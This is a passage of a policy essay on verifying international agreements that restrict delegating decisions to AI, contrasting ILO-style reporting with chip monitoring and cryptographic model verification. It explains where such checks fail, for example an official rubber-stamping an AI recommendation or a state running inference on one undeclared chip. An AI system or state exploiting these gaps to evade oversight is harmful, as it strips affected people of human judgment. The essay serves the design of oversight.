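A government can inspect its own benefits offices, but other governments may want proof that it does. The ILO has supervised its members' labour laws for about a century, though it has no inspectors who can enter a factory.

A state that has ratified Convention No. 81 reports on it every three years. It must send copies of the report to its national unions and employers' organisations, which can add comments. The ILO's committee of experts compares these comments with the government's report and publishes its criticisms. Delegates then question some governments in public at the annual conference. Unions and employers can also formally allege that a state is not observing a convention. Another state that has ratified the same convention can file a complaint, which may lead to a commission of inquiry.

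This procedure can work even when a government refuses to cooperate. In the late 1990s Myanmar did not admit a commission of inquiry into forced labour. The commission took testimony from about 250 witnesses, many of whom had fled to neighbouring countries, and concluded that forced labour was widespread. In 2000 the ILO's conference called on its members to review their relations with Myanmar, the first time it had done so for any country. But the procedure took years, and forced labour did not stop at once.

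The witnesses from Myanmar knew that soldiers had forced them to work, but a family that has lost its benefits usually doesn't know whether an official or a program made the decision. So the ILO's method would depend much more on unions in the offices concerned if it were used for AI delegation, and many countries don't allow independent unions.

### What chips and data centres can prove

Proposals from 2025 for checking AI agreements between states mostly rely on monitoring computers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes security features built into chips and separate devices that monitor a data centre's network traffic or power use. The draft treaty on superintelligence would gather large groups of chips in declared facilities, where inspectors could watch them. Both mainly cover large-scale AI.

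Cryptography can also help prove which model ran. A state hands over a digital fingerprint of its approved model and keeps a sealed log of the questions and answers. Inspectors choose some questions at random, and a computer that both sides trust runs them again. If the answers match, the approved model very probably produced them. Other methods can prove this without showing inspectors the model, but they need much more computing power. Much of this technology still needs development and testing before governments can rely on it.

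Suppose it all works, and two neighbouring states agree that only humans may refuse asylum. One of them uses an AI to recommend decisions.

1. The chips' records show that the computers were busy at three on Tuesday morning.
2. The repeated run proves that the approved model read application 612 and recommended refusal.
3. At ten o'clock an official opens the application and refuses it.
4. She may have spent an hour on it or clicked without reading. The model had finished seven hours earlier, so the chips performed the same calculations in both cases.
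5. The two cases leave identical computing records, and an inspector who has only those records cannot tell them apart.

More precise chips or stronger cryptography would not supply the missing evidence, because it was never in the computer that ran the model. Inspectors can still use the records to prove that the AI made its recommendation before the official decided. If they find the recommendations, they can also disprove a state's claim that it uses no AI for asylum decisions.

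Finding undeclared chips is difficult because making decisions takes far less computing than training a model. A model with 10 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, performs about 20 billion operations for each token, or fragment of a word, that it reads. Reading 1,000 applications of 5,000 tokens each therefore takes about 10^17 operations. A high-end AI chip from 2023 can do roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so it would need about four minutes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers activities that use thousands of such chips, but a state could process all its asylum applications on a single undeclared one.

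### Where reports from states could be enough

Reports and complaints on the ILO model could be enough for decisions such as dismissals and benefit refusals. A government that secretly lets software refuse benefits saves some money and harms mostly its own residents, so other states lose little if they discover it three years later. Companies in one country that save money by letting AI dismiss people gain an advantage over foreign competitors, but the ILO has long dealt with this kind of advantage through reports and public criticism.

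States sometimes comply with agreements that nobody verifies. Gubrud and Altmann give the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers as examples. For landmines, they say a monitoring project run by non-governmental organisations does much of what an official verifier would do. A similar project for AI delegation could collect court cases, union complaints and results from inspectorates' planted-error tests, and compare them with what governments report. It would reveal more about countries with free courts and unions than about others.

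Asylum is a harder case, because one state's wrongful refusals can send people across its neighbour's border. Reports would be more convincing if the two states' inspectorates ran planted-error tests in each other's offices. They could use invented applications without seeing real ones, and neither government would have to reveal military or commercial secrets.

With weapons, a state could gain a decisive advantage before anyone read its next report. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann combine the sealed records with national intelligence and routine inspections of the places where states develop, test, store and use such weapons. They expect these measures to reveal any violation large enough to threaten another state's security. Smaller violations might go undetected, and inspectors would see no violation if a soldier approved every target the machine proposed.

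A three-year reporting cycle would also be too slow for decisions about training and releasing the most powerful AI models. In six months, Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research work to leading a substantial part of it. Because only a few companies make these decisions, and each makes them rarely, states could agree to place foreign inspectors at those companies. The inspectors would have the right to read each proposal before the managers approve it and to question the managers separately about why they approved it. The companies' governments would have to let a rival's experts see some of their most valuable secrets, and none has offered to so far.
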